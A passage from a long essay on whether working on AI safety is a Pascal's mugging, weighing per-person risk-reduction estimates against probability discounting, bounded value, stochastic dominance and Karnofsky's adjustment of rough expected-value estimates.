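The third step is the easiest to attack. Wiblin checked his 1% by noting that five more people would increase the effort at the time by 20%, which implies that about 25 people were already working on the problem. If a thousand people now do comparable work, five more would increase the effort by 0.5%. If their effect shrank in proportion, each would avert 1.5 microdooms instead of 60, which is still 75 times the break-even point of one in 50 million. For someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at 80% instead of 10%, the answer is eight times larger, or 12 microdooms.

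Wiblin also listed four possibilities: the fears are mistaken, the problem is fairly easy, it is a close call, or it is almost impossible. An extra person matters mostly in the close call. Someone who puts p(doom) at 99% because they think the problem is hopeless should therefore expect to achieve very little by working on it.

### Engines, bridges and asteroids

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, looks for comparable odds in safety engineering. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours. Airliners can fly and land with one engine out, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and hold a briefing before each flight on what to do if an engine fails during take-off. The most recent fatal crashes from engine failure that Lewis could find happened in the 1990s, and he puts the risk at no more than one in a million flights. Each precaution removes only part of that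 risk. A pilot who skipped the briefing would almost certainly land safely, but nobody thinks that holding it means falling for Pascal's mugging.

Lewis makes the same point about civil engineering, where he thinks disasters may be as rare as one per million structures per year. A careless inspection seldom brings a building down, but people still respect careful inspectors. Astronomers who track asteroids work on an even smaller risk. Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing collision at one in a million to one in ten million per century.

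Lewis also likes that this work is unheroic. If one person has to prevent a disaster, the engineers have already left too little margin for error. He hopes that existential risks will turn out to be as remote as plane crashes, with each worker making them slightly more remote, although he thinks the risks are in fact much higher.

Lewis admits that some of these precautions may be excessive. Airlines might do better to accept an extra disaster or two each year and spend the savings elsewhere. But showing that would require comparing the costs with the benefits, and Lewis complains that the charge of Pascal's mugging lets people skip the comparison.

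### Yudkowsky's disavowals

Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, has denied for years that the case for AI safety is an example of it. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he complained that people say "Pascal's wager" as soon as they hear of a large payoff, and then assume that the probability is tiny. One of his examples was cryonics, in which people are frozen after they die in the hope that later technology can revive them. A critic hears that the payoff might be a thousand extra years of life, notices that this could justify the gamble even at tiny odds, and concludes that the odds are tiny, although nobody has given a reason to think so.

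He went further in 2013, in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, where he rejected any reasoning about existential risk that multiplies tiny probabilities by large impacts. He wrote that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is "almost certainly doomed in ...".

He illustrated this with a conversation among physicists. Leo Szilard, the first to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

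Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's mistake was putting the chance of a chain reaction at only ten per cent, though the story seems to support multiplying a low probability by a large impact. Nothing in known physics made a chain reaction unlikely. Yudkowsky also suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's answer, he would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, or whatever number let him dismiss the possibility.

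In *Pascal's Muggle*, another of his essays from 2013, he argues that nobody needs to rely on tiny probabilities, because people alive before the arrival of very powerful AI should expect to find plenty of medium-sized chances to affect the whole future. He also regrets having invented the phrase "Pascal's mugging", because people had begun to use it for the feeling of being pressed by any high-stakes appeal. The medium-sized chances are easier to believe in for humanity, or for a large organisation, than for one person choosing a job.

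Yudkowsky does not rely on the argument from people now alive either. In a forum dispute, he typed "PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS" three times in a row and called seven billion lives a "stupidly low number", because future galaxies are worth so much more. He accepts the enormous payoffs described in the previous section but not the long odds. He added that he doesn't take on long-term projects with a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

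That seems to rule out Wiblin's researcher, whose chance is one in 17,000. Yudkowsky avoids this result by applying his limit to the project as a whole. If research on safe AI has a serious chance of saving the world, humanity should put a lot of effort into it, and each added unit of effort will inevitably account for a very small slice of that chance. He would call it a Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability. (Whether a small share of a large effort is a good enough reason for the person who supplies it is the subject of the later section on adding up small contributions.)

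The dispute was about a recorded talk that critics had cited as a Pascalian appeal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded. The speaker multiplied four probabilities:

- 80% that someone eventually builds advanced AI
- 80% that it kills us if it has no safeguards
- 40% that humanity manages to build safeguards
- 30% that current work is the reason it manages

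The product is a little over 7%, which Yudkowsky compared to the odds of an internet startup succeeding. He thought the 30% was arguably too low, since any later success would probably have had something to do with MIRI. His critic replied that a donor would need a 30% chance that humanity survives if MIRI gets the money and dies if it doesn't, and doubted that any donor could be so confident. The critic is right about what the donor needs to know, because MIRI could contribute to a success that would have happened without it, and then the donation would make no difference to survival.

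### Which probability matters

The same disagreement came up again in 2026. The blogger Ozy Brennan had been asking people in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was in the next decade, and reports their answers in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them said that the chance was one in a sextillion but that the size of the future made up for it.

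Brennan considers 10% a normal probability. If your library gives away ice cream one day a week and you have forgotten which day, nobody accuses you of chasing an infinitesimal chance when you stop by to check. Brennan's own estimate of the risk is closer to 1%, about the chance that someone has red hair, which Brennan considers high enough to justify strict regulation. A commenter who works in AI safety replied that the comparison to Pascal's wager can still hold, because a typical person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even if the risk is not.

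Thornley made the same objection in April 2026, in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, with his story of the stranger and God's coin. The story would also work with an asteroid. If one had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, a stranger in an alley who claimed he could steer it would be no more believable.

The baseline risk sets a maximum on the difference one person can make, but no minimum. Nobody can lower a 10% risk by more than ten percentage points. On Wiblin's figures, everyone's harder and earlier work together could remove up to 30% of that risk, or three percentage points. One person lowers it by 0.006 percentage points, which is 500 times less.

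This is why, as Thornley conceded, a high p(doom) is a better answer when the question is what a government should do. A government can fund a large part of the work or restrict what companies build, so its chance of making a difference may be closer to the three points than to the 0.006.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, makes the public version of the argument. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. He dismisses the objection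 about Pascal's mugging because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a fair answer to a scientific journal or a ministry, but a software engineer could accept the whole argument and still have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of affecting the outcome.

A reader of Brennan's essay suggested that people who accuse longtermists of Pascalian reasoning may be referring to the probability that septillions of future people will ever exist. A high risk of extinction lowers that probability, so citing a 50% risk strengthens the accusation. This criticism does not apply to the argument based on people now alive.

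Thornley thinks that your own chance of averting the catastrophe is high enough that working on AI safety is not a Pascal's wager. He argues that the situation is still open and that you are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so you can influence them through a short chain of people. Another reader agreed, saying from experience that American policymakers and their staff are fairly easy to meet.

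This shows that you could reach powerful people, but not that you could change what they do. Suppose each of four steps has a one-in-ten chance of passing your influence along, and a president persuaded in this way has a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing the catastrophe. Your chance is then one in a million. If each step instead has a one-in-a-hundred chance, yours is one in ten billion, which is too low to beat the donor. Thornley says that your odds are far better than "1 in a bajillion", the odds he gives the stranger. That is an easy standard to meet, and his case still needs an estimate like Wiblin's.

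### Seat belts, lotteries and religions

A reader asked Thornley how high the odds should be before someone devotes a career to them, given that wearing a seat belt or buying insurance requires so little. Comparing the time spent per life saved answers part of this objection. Suppose fastening a seat belt takes two seconds and has a one in ten million chance of saving your life on a given drive. People would then spend about 5,600 hours fastening seat belts for each life saved. At Wiblin's odds, an 80,000-hour career saves one life in expectation for every ten minutes of work.

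If expected value is the right guide at these odds, the size of the stake doesn't count against the career. It does count if you can reasonably be more cautious with your whole working life than with the two seconds it takes to fasten a seat belt, and the seat belt comparison doesn't show whether that extra caution is reasonable.

Repetition makes a bigger difference. Lewis estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. If you did it once a day for sixty years, your chance of serious injury would be around one in six. The habit of looking is therefore quite likely to protect you at some point, even though it is very unlikely to on any given day.

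The same is true of a career in aviation safety. Price's figure of 100,000 flights a day gives about 1.1 billion flights over thirty years. An accident investigator whose work lowered the risk of a serious accident by one in a billion per flight could expect to prevent about one. Wiblin's researcher has a 99.994% chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, because the researcher's reduction in risk is also small but applies to a single event rather than to a billion separate flights.

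Insurance is a poor comparison for a related reason. A fire policy pays whenever the house burns down, but a career that lowers a 10% risk of catastrophe by 0.006 percentage points would prevent the catastrophe in only about one in 1,700 of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

In a forum discussion, one effective altruist accepted odds close to Wiblin's, guessing that a typical AI safety worker reduces the risk by about 50 in a million or less. But this person said they would not devote their life to a religion at those odds, even to win infinite bliss. The stakes in AI are smaller than that, so a career in AI safety also seemed Pascalian to them.

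One person answered that 50 in a million is one in 20,000, and that people wouldn't call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with those odds if it paid out more than it took in. The same person said that people don't call it Pascalian to vote, fight in a war or campaign for a policy that might prevent nuclear war. The sceptic replied that voting takes little commitment, and that a whole career in nuclear policy would also seem Pascalian unless it did some good that didn't depend on preventing a war. The sceptic was willing to spend a limited share of their time and money on long shots.

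Neither comparison settles the question. Many people would buy a ticket in that lottery, but few would work forty years for one. Religion is a bad test because joining one religion could get you punished if another is true. If several such religions each have a 50-in-a-million chance of being true, declining to join one shows little about how you should treat other bets at the same odds. A closer parallel in AI safety would be the chance that your work makes a catastrophe more likely. Thornley agreed with a reader that people should take that chance into account before joining.

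People who think that small odds can be ordinary disagree about how small those odds can be. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* tells readers to think again before dismissing a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a Pascal's mugging. It says that nobody makes this complaint about the risk of nuclear war over Ukraine, and suggests that people make it only when a conclusion would require them to change their lives.

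| Who | Position | What the odds describe |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Won't take on a long project at 1 in 2,000 | The whole project's chance of saving the world |
| *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* | Won't dismiss anything above 1 in 10,000 | The chance that the danger is real |
| The forum sceptic | Won't give a career at 1 in 20,000 | One person's effect on the risk |
| Lewis | Won't dismiss anything at or above 1 in a million | A risk, or one person's reduction of it |

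Only Lewis and the sceptic give a limit that applies directly to Wiblin's figure of one in 17,000. The sceptic's limit is very close to that figure, and the sceptic thinks the comparison with everyday precautions fails for something as large as a career.

Lewis's examples also have better evidence behind them. Airlines have counted engine failures over millions of flights, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. One reader suggested that the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the probability. In the reader's view, a one-in-a-trillion chance based on good astronomical data would be worth acting on, while a made-up probability could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis would rather lower the estimate as far as the weak evidence requires and then take the result at face value.

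Even at face value, his defense doesn't cover every career that beats the donor. It applies to odds of one in a million or better, and he allows that different rules may hold at one in 10⁶⁰. A career matches the donor's 160 lives at odds of one in 50 million. People whose odds fall between one in 50 million and one in a million can't use the examples of pilots and building inspectors, and have to defend the expected value rule itself. Anyone who does use those examples needs a reason to think their own odds are at least one in a million. Wiblin's reason was a guess of 1%, checked against a field of about 25 people.

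## The view that very small probabilities may be ignored

The forum sceptic who would not devote a career to a one-in-20,000 chance could defend that refusal by appealing to probability discounting, the rule that probabilities below some threshold count as zero. Under this rule, if your personal difference, *d*, is below the threshold, you would choose between careers based on whatever else they offer.

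The idea is about three centuries old. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the St Petersburg game, which in its modern form pays you $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The prize doubles each time the probability halves, so every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value. The game can last any number of flips, so the total is infinite. Bernoulli's solution, quoted in Kosonen (2022), *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, was that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". If you ignore every result less likely than one in 10,000, only the first 13 lengths count, and the game is worth about $13.

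### The case for a threshold

Kosonen tells a story in which the long-run argument for maximising expected value backfires. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If the coin lands on heads, there will be an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands on tails, everyone on Earth will suffer fifty years of excruciating pain. Satan will repeat the offer every fifty years for a billion years, but the chance that the coin ever lands on heads is so small that nobody could write it out. The prize is large enough to outweigh this, so Pascal accepts. The coin lands on tails, and Pascal says the future is still great in expectation.

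Here, refusing every time is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best in the long run. So if the reason for following expected value is that it nearly always does well over time, that reason doesn't apply to tiny probabilities. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, draws the same lesson from the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason, and concludes that we should discount very small probabilities to zero.

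A career in AI safety is much less grim than Satan's offer, but appealing to the long run doesn't help there either. If *d* is 50 in a million, you would need nearly 14,000 careers, each aimed at a separate catastrophe, to have an even chance of averting at least one.

### Where the threshold goes

Kosonen reports three thresholds and the reasons for them. Buffon and Condorcet were French thinkers of the eighteenth century.

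| Who | Threshold | Reason | A *d* of 50 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | Ignored |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a man's chance of dying within a day at 47 and at 37 | Counts |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row | Counts |

The choice of threshold matters a great deal for careers, though it hardly matters for the St Petersburg game, which is worth about $13 with Buffon's threshold, $17 with Condorcet's and $50 with Monton's. Jurkovic's estimates of 10 to 49 microdooms are all below Buffon's threshold but above Condorcet's, as is Wiblin's original estimate of 60. Wiblin's estimate adjusted for a larger field is 1.5 microdooms, which is below both thresholds.

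Monton's threshold gives almost nobody a reason to ignore the argument for working on AI safety. A career needs a one in 50 million chance of success to match the donor's 160 lives, and that chance is 40 million times Monton's limit. If the argument counts ten quadrillion future lives, the break-even chance falls to about one in 60 trillion, which is still above the limit. His rule does let Pascal refuse to hand over his wallet, since Pascal gave the mugger only one chance in ten quadrillion of keeping his promise.

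So anyone who declines to work on AI safety on these grounds needs a threshold near Buffon's, and Buffon's reason doesn't fit a career well. A man of 56 may sensibly ignore a one in 10,000 chance of dying today, but over a year that daily chance adds up to about 3.6%, and he may sensibly buy life insurance. Buffon observed how people treat a risk that lasts a day, while someone choosing a career is deciding about forty years. Condorcet's reason, that nobody would worry about the difference he measured, has the same weakness.

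Monton thinks the threshold is subjective, so each person may set their own within reason. Kosonen finds this acceptable for a person's own preferences but less acceptable in ethics, where the question is which option is actually better. If eight billion other people might die, it's hard to see why your choice of threshold should determine how much their lives matter.

Under Buffon's threshold, a one in 9,999 chance of saving everyone alive is worth about 800,000 lives, but a one in 10,001 chance is worth none. Beckstead and Thomas object that no threshold rules out all the bets that seem absurd and only those. With a threshold just below one in 2 quadrillion, a chance of exactly one in 2 quadrillion can still be better than any certain gain if the prize is large enough, and that bet seems no more sensible than one at slightly longer odds. Making the threshold vague makes the jump less abrupt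 but still leaves absurd bets above it.

### Limits to precision

The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that a decision can be fully rational without being accurate to the last decimal place. He concludes that you may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some level, though you don't have to. This reason for discounting small probabilities doesn't depend on what people happen to ignore.

According to Kosonen, Smith doesn't propose one threshold for every decision, and his rule may not apply to gambles with only finitely many possible outcomes. That makes the rule awkward to use against the argument for working on AI safety, which in its simplest form involves only two outcomes, averting the catastrophe or failing to avert it.

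The research group Rethink Priorities argues in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* that evidence is usually too imprecise to give a very improbable outcome a determinate probability, which is sometimes a good reason to round the probability down to zero. The threshold for rounding down then depends on how much you know. Airlines have enough data to take a risk of one in a million seriously, while someone guessing at their own effect on AI may be unable to tell one in a million from one in a trillion. But that person may be equally unable to tell one in a million from one in ten thousand. The imprecision shows that the estimate is unreliable, but it takes a further argument to show that zero is the best replacement.

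### A career or a day's work

Suppose you spread a personal difference of 50 in a million evenly over 10,000 working days. Each day then has a 5 in a billion chance of making the difference. Condorcet's threshold would have you take the job, because the career as a whole is above it, and then stay in bed every morning, because no single day is. (Monton's threshold avoids this. Even one second of an 80,000-hour career is some 350 times more likely to make the difference than his limit requires.)

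Ignoring small dangers causes the same problem. If each press of a button pays you a dollar and has a one in 20,000 chance of killing you, Buffon's threshold lets you ignore the danger every time. But if you set out to press it 20,000 times, you have about a 63% chance of dying before you finish.

Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about series of choices in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). As Kosonen reports, Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. You would then treat all 20,000 presses as one decision and not press the button. You would also treat your whole career as one decision, which brings the probability back to 50 in a million.

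Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is difficult to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. For seat belts, the sceptic can respond by considering many drives together. If a seat belt has a one in ten million chance of saving your life on a single drive, that chance is well below Buffon's threshold, but over 50,000 drives it rises to about one in 200, which is well above it. A sceptic who groups choices this way can wear a seat belt on every drive and still turn down a career with a one in 20,000 chance of success.

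Voting is harder to justify for a person who ignores chances below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, because even a lifetime of votes in a large country will usually give them a far smaller chance of deciding a national election. They need some other reason to vote. Kokotajlo calls it naive to say that reducing existential risk should come first even if the chance is one in a quadrillion, and doesn't conclude that every tiny chance deserves its full weight.

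The reply also needs a rule for deciding which choices to group together. Your own working days seem to belong together. If the careers of colleagues trying to prevent the same catastrophe also belong in the group, the total probability may clear Buffon's threshold easily. The section on adding up small contributions discusses whether those careers belong.

### A small chance or a small change

So far we have compared *d* with the threshold. But *d* is a change in a probability, and some versions of discounting don't apply the threshold to changes.

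The simplest version of this view, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, ignores any individual outcome whose probability is below the threshold. Suppose the baseline risk of catastrophe is 10% and your joining would lower it to 9.995%. If catastrophe and survival are the only two outcomes, both have probabilities far above Buffon's threshold. Naive discounting therefore ignores neither, and joining keeps its full expected value of 400,000 present lives.

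In other versions, you start from what would happen if you did nothing and consider how likely you are to change it. Joining improves matters only if you avert the catastrophe. The probability of that is 50 in a million, which is below Buffon's threshold, so you ignore it. The expected number of lives saved then falls from 400,000 to zero, even though the career and the threshold are the same as in the previous version.

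If the view applies only to the probabilities of outcomes, a high p(doom) does answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, contrary to Thornley, because the high baseline risk keeps catastrophe in the calculation. But this version also implies that you should hand your wallet to Thornley's stranger. Heaven and hell each have a 50% chance, so neither is ignored, and the stranger's tiny influence over God's coin counts in full.

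Kosonen finds a similar fault in more refined versions based on final outcomes. They imply that you should pay Pascal's mugger if you already had a reasonable chance, for an unrelated reason, of something equally good, such as going to heaven. She thinks that measuring gains and losses from a baseline is closer to what people want from discounting. A sceptic about AI safety careers needs this baseline version.

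### What discounting does to the far future

Kosonen's working paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) examines whether discounting very small probabilities undermines longtermism, the view that the far future should come first. She concludes that it does not, according to *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a post on the EA Forum. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she simply answers yes when asked whether someone who discounts should still be a longtermist.

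Her thesis considers three probabilities that a critic might want to ignore:

- The probability of an existential catastrophe. Anyone who puts it at 10%, or even 1%, is far above all three thresholds.
- The probability that the future will be very large. Bostrom gave his estimate of 10⁵² lives a 1% chance of being correct, which is also high enough.
- The probability that one person makes a difference. This is where a career is most likely to fail the test.

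The first two can survive discounting, but the third does not. You could then believe that protecting the far future is the most important thing humanity can do and still have no reason to do it yourself. Kosonen considers whether people should instead look at their chance of making a difference together, which again depends on how small contributions add up. She also says discounting might change what longtermists should focus on.

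### Losing money by ignoring small risks

Naive discounting goes wrong even in very simple choices. It implies that a free lottery ticket with a million-dollar prize is no better than no ticket if the chance of winning is below the threshold. The obvious fix is to use the ignored probabilities to break ties. Someone choosing between two otherwise equally good jobs would then take the one that might avert a catastrophe, even if the chance were one in a billion.

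Tie-breakers aren't enough. Suppose the threshold is 3% and you can choose between these gambles:

| | Chance of $10 | Chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 50% | 1% |
| Second gamble | 49% | 2% |

The second gamble is better because it replaces a 1% chance of $10 with a 1% chance of $100. But both gambles' chances of $100 are below the threshold, so a person who ignores them prefers the first gamble for its higher chance of $10. Kosonen describes versions of the view that avoid this mistake by comparing the chances of getting *at least* each amount. Each gamble gives a 51% chance of at least $10, so they tie, and the tie-breaker correctly picks the second.

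Someone who follows these better versions can still be money-pumped, which means being led through a series of offers to pay for what they could have had for free. In Kosonen's example, the threshold for ignoring a probability is 2%. You hold a ticket with a 98% chance of paying you $1. In the other 2% of cases, a coin toss decides whether you win $1 or lose $1 million. The overall chance of losing the million is 1%, so you ignore it and value the ticket as a 99% chance of $1.

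1. A trader says that if the coin toss comes up, he will let you walk away with nothing instead.
2. You know you would accept, because by then the chance of losing a million would be one half.
3. That leaves you, as things stand now, with a 98% chance of a dollar and no chance of a loss. You prefer the original ticket, which gives you 99%, because you still ignore the million.
4. You therefore pay the trader a small fee to withdraw his offer.

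You could have kept the original ticket for free by refusing every offer. Worse, you have paid to lose your only way out of the coin toss. Resolving at the start to turn down the way out and toss the coin if it came to that would mean risking a million dollars for an even chance of winning another million, which Kosonen says no reasonable view recommends. She adds that the reply to Isaacs, about judging similar choices together, does not help here.

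A career can have the same structure. Suppose a student has a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a senior post in government, and anyone in that post has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. At the start, the student's chance of preventing it is one in a million, which is below Condorcet's threshold, so he would ignore it. In the post, the chance would be one in 1,000, which is above the threshold. A student who used this threshold would refuse to start a career that they would think extremely valuable to continue once they reached the post.

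Kosonen concludes that these problems make discounting less plausible as a theory of rational choice. But fanatics are also vulnerable to a money pump. Whatever finite prize they win in the St Petersburg game, they would pay $100 to exchange it for another play. Knowing this, they would pay $50 beforehand to stop themselves from making the exchange. Elsewhere in the same thesis, Kosonen says that we have to discount very small probabilities to avoid what happens to expected utility maximisers in such cases. The money pump against discounting is therefore a poor reason to go back to fanaticism, though it is a good reason to doubt that anyone has found the right rule for discounting.

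### A limit on how much value can count

You can refuse extreme bets without ignoring any probability if you put a limit on value. On this view, saving more lives is always better, but each life adds a little less value than the one before, and the total never passes some maximum.

Ignoring very small probabilities departs less from standard theory than it seems to. Decision theorists usually derive the expected utility rule from a set of conditions for consistent preferences. Tarsney points out that these conditions require you to maximise the expectation of some quantity that rises with the number of lives saved, which need not be the number itself. That quantity can level off as early as you like. Kosonen goes further and says that the standard conditions require it to have a limit.

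A limit on how much an outcome can count weakens the far-future argument for the career much more than the argument from people now alive. Suppose nothing can count for more than a hundred billion lives. Bostrom's reduction in risk of one part in 10²⁰ is then worth at most a billionth of a life, instead of 10³⁰ lives. The argument from people now alive is almost unchanged, because eight billion is well below the limit. For the donor's 160 lives to outweigh one microdoom, the limit would have to be below 160 million lives. You would have to believe that saving everyone on Earth is less than 160 million times as good as saving one person. A higher limit may therefore suit people who find the far-future argument absurd and the present-day one reasonable.

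It comes at a moral price. The timid person who turned down 10⁸⁰ happy years to avoid a second of misery was reasoning with such a limit. Kosonen gives a case where there is also a limit on how bad things can get:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option C | Many unhappy lives | One person gets a lollipop |
| Option D | Far more unhappy lives | Two people get lollipops |

If the unhappy lives in option C already bring the world close to the limit, the extra ones in option D make the world almost no worse, so the second lollipop can make D the better choice.

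A limit on value also makes the past matter again. If the past contained enough good to bring the world's total value near the limit, even a huge further benefit adds little. Kosonen describes a choice between a great benefit that you get if the past was great, which is likely, and a modest benefit that you get if the past was mediocre, which is unlikely. Given the limit, the smaller and less likely benefit can be the better choice. Similarly, a very good past could be a reason to worry less about human extinction, which few people would accept.

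### Stochastic dominance as the whole test

Tarsney's alternative sets no limit on value. He proposes that you may choose any option unless another stochastically dominates it. In the section on fanaticism, the career dominated the donor's gift because it gave a better chance of reaching every level of value.

Consider an act that costs one life with a probability of one half, saves two lives with probability *p*, and otherwise does nothing. Expected value favors the act over doing nothing if *p* is above 25%. Taken by itself, the act doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might leave the world one life worse off. Now suppose you are also unsure how good the world is apart from the act, and are 95% confident only that its value lies within a range 1,000 lives wide.

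For any target level of value, the act gets the world to the target if the world would otherwise have fallen short by up to two lives and the act saves two. It makes the world miss the target if the world would otherwise have reached it with less than one life to spare and the act costs one. Your uncertainty is spread over hundreds of lives, so the world is about twice as likely to be in the two-life range as in the one-life range. The act is therefore more likely to help than to hurt roughly when 2 × *p* is greater than 1 × ½, which is also when its expected value is positive. The probabilities aren't perfectly even, so *p* has to be slightly higher than that condition requires for the act to dominate.

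| Lives saved if the act succeeds | Expected value favors it if *p* is above | Dominance requires it if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25.23% |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 0.30% |

With 2,000 lives at stake, expected value favors the act at a chance of one in 4,000, but dominance doesn't require it until the chance is about one in 333. Between those odds, dominance permits either taking the gamble or declining it. The two rules differ here because the prize is now larger than the whole range of your uncertainty, so most of its size doesn't improve the chance of reaching a given target.

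Your real uncertainty about the value of the world is much greater than 1,000 lives. Nobody knows how far the universe extends beyond the part we can observe, or how many beings live in it. Tarsney thinks that even the range containing the middle half of the probability should be at least a billion lives wide. If it is exactly that wide, a chance of averting an existential catastrophe has to be above roughly one in a billion to dominate saving one life for certain. Even an infinite payoff would barely change this threshold.

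To dominate the donor's 160 lives, the chance must meet a higher threshold, which is somewhere between one in five million and one in four million on the same assumption. A career at one microdoom meets it, as does a career at 50 microdooms. A career at one in 50 million, where expected value breaks even, does not, so that person is free to stay with the charities. The threshold is lower if the uncertainty is wider than a billion lives.

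This result is a problem for the sceptic who discounts changes from a baseline. Under that version, with Buffon's threshold, a person with a 50 in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe should ignore it and save the 160 lives, although joining would give the world a better chance of reaching every level of value. Kosonen notes that such versions must sometimes recommend a dominated option because they leave out uncertainty about the rest of the world. The sceptic can still reply that they care about the good they add themselves, not the world's total.

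## The view that the estimates cannot be trusted

You could give every probability its full weight, however small, and still turn down a career in AI safety because you don't trust the estimates. An estimate of *d*, your personal difference, usually multiplies several guesses together, as Wiblin's did. If his estimate of 60 microdooms is mostly guesswork, so is the figure of 480,000 lives calculated from it.

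### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the mathematics of this doubt in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was answering donors who admit that their estimates are rough but take them at face value because they consider them unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high.

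Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. If you take the averages literally, you eat at the new one. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66. If a restaurant site did the same, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

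The ten extra reviews stand for a prior, which is what you would expect before seeing any evidence about this particular beer. An estimate of what a charity can achieve comes with no reviews to count. Karnofsky instead compares how widely the true values vary with how large the estimate's error might be. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula for him. It assumes that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a prior centred on zero it reads:

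> adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose the good that your actions do has a standard deviation of 1 unit. Someone estimates that an action would do 1,000 units of good, but the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 1,000 units. The formula multiplies 1,000 by 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000), which leaves about 0.001 units.

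A smaller estimate of 10, with an error of 10, leaves about 0.1. So when the error is as large as the estimate, bolder claims are worth less. This gives Karnofsky a reply to Pascal's mugger, because the more the mugger promises, the less his offer is worth. It also shows why an ordinary safety margin isn't enough. A donor who allows a 99.99% chance that the estimate of 1,000 is worthless might feel cautious, but that still leaves 0.1, a hundred times what the formula gives.

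Agreement between estimates helps if they are independent, because their errors partly cancel. But it would take a million independent estimates of 1,000 for the formula to give the action a value of 500.

The same formula applies to the career. Suppose you think careers typically do good on the scale of the donor's 160 lives, and use a prior with that spread. Jurkovic's lower estimate of 10 microdooms comes to 80,000 present lives. If the error in that estimate is also 80,000 lives, the formula cuts the estimate to about a third of one life, and giving to the charities remains the better choice.

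### A prior with a heavier tail

That result depends on the prior being a normal distribution, or bell curve. If its standard deviation is 1, the probability of a value above 1,000 has more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point. Nobody's experience of ordinary actions could justify so much confidence that an action's value is not that high.

In the comments under the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates, but he denied that the right prior for cases like Pascal's mugging is normal, or even normal on a logarithmic scale. He wrote that health programmes don't fit such a curve either, because some save as much money as they cost and so have no upper limit on their cost-effectiveness.

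The Cauchy distribution, the curve with extreme values from the discussion of stochastic dominance, shows how much this matters. With a spread of 1, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a value above 1,000.

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.016 | about 360 |

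With the heavier tail, a mugger neither gains nor loses by raising his offer. Better evidence also makes much more difference. With an error of 80,000, the 10-microdoom career is worth about 150 lives, close to what the donor saves. Cutting the error to 20,000 would raise the career's value to about 40,000 lives.

People who accept Karnofsky's method can disagree completely about whether to work on AI safety because they start from different priors. He admits that he cannot state his own prior for charities. Any prior has to be based on a group of similar cases, and people can disagree about which cases are similar. He relies instead on rules of thumb, and trusts his intuitions more than his formula. One of his rules is to ask for more evidence the more an action demands of him, so a request to change careers would need strong evidence.

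Ord complained that the post confused the rule of choosing the highest expected value with the way people calculate it. Amodei replied in the same discussion that expected value may be the right goal in principle, but that writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a bad way to pursue it because the calculations are too hard to get right. On that view, you could accept every premise of the career argument and still refuse to base your decision on it.

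### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

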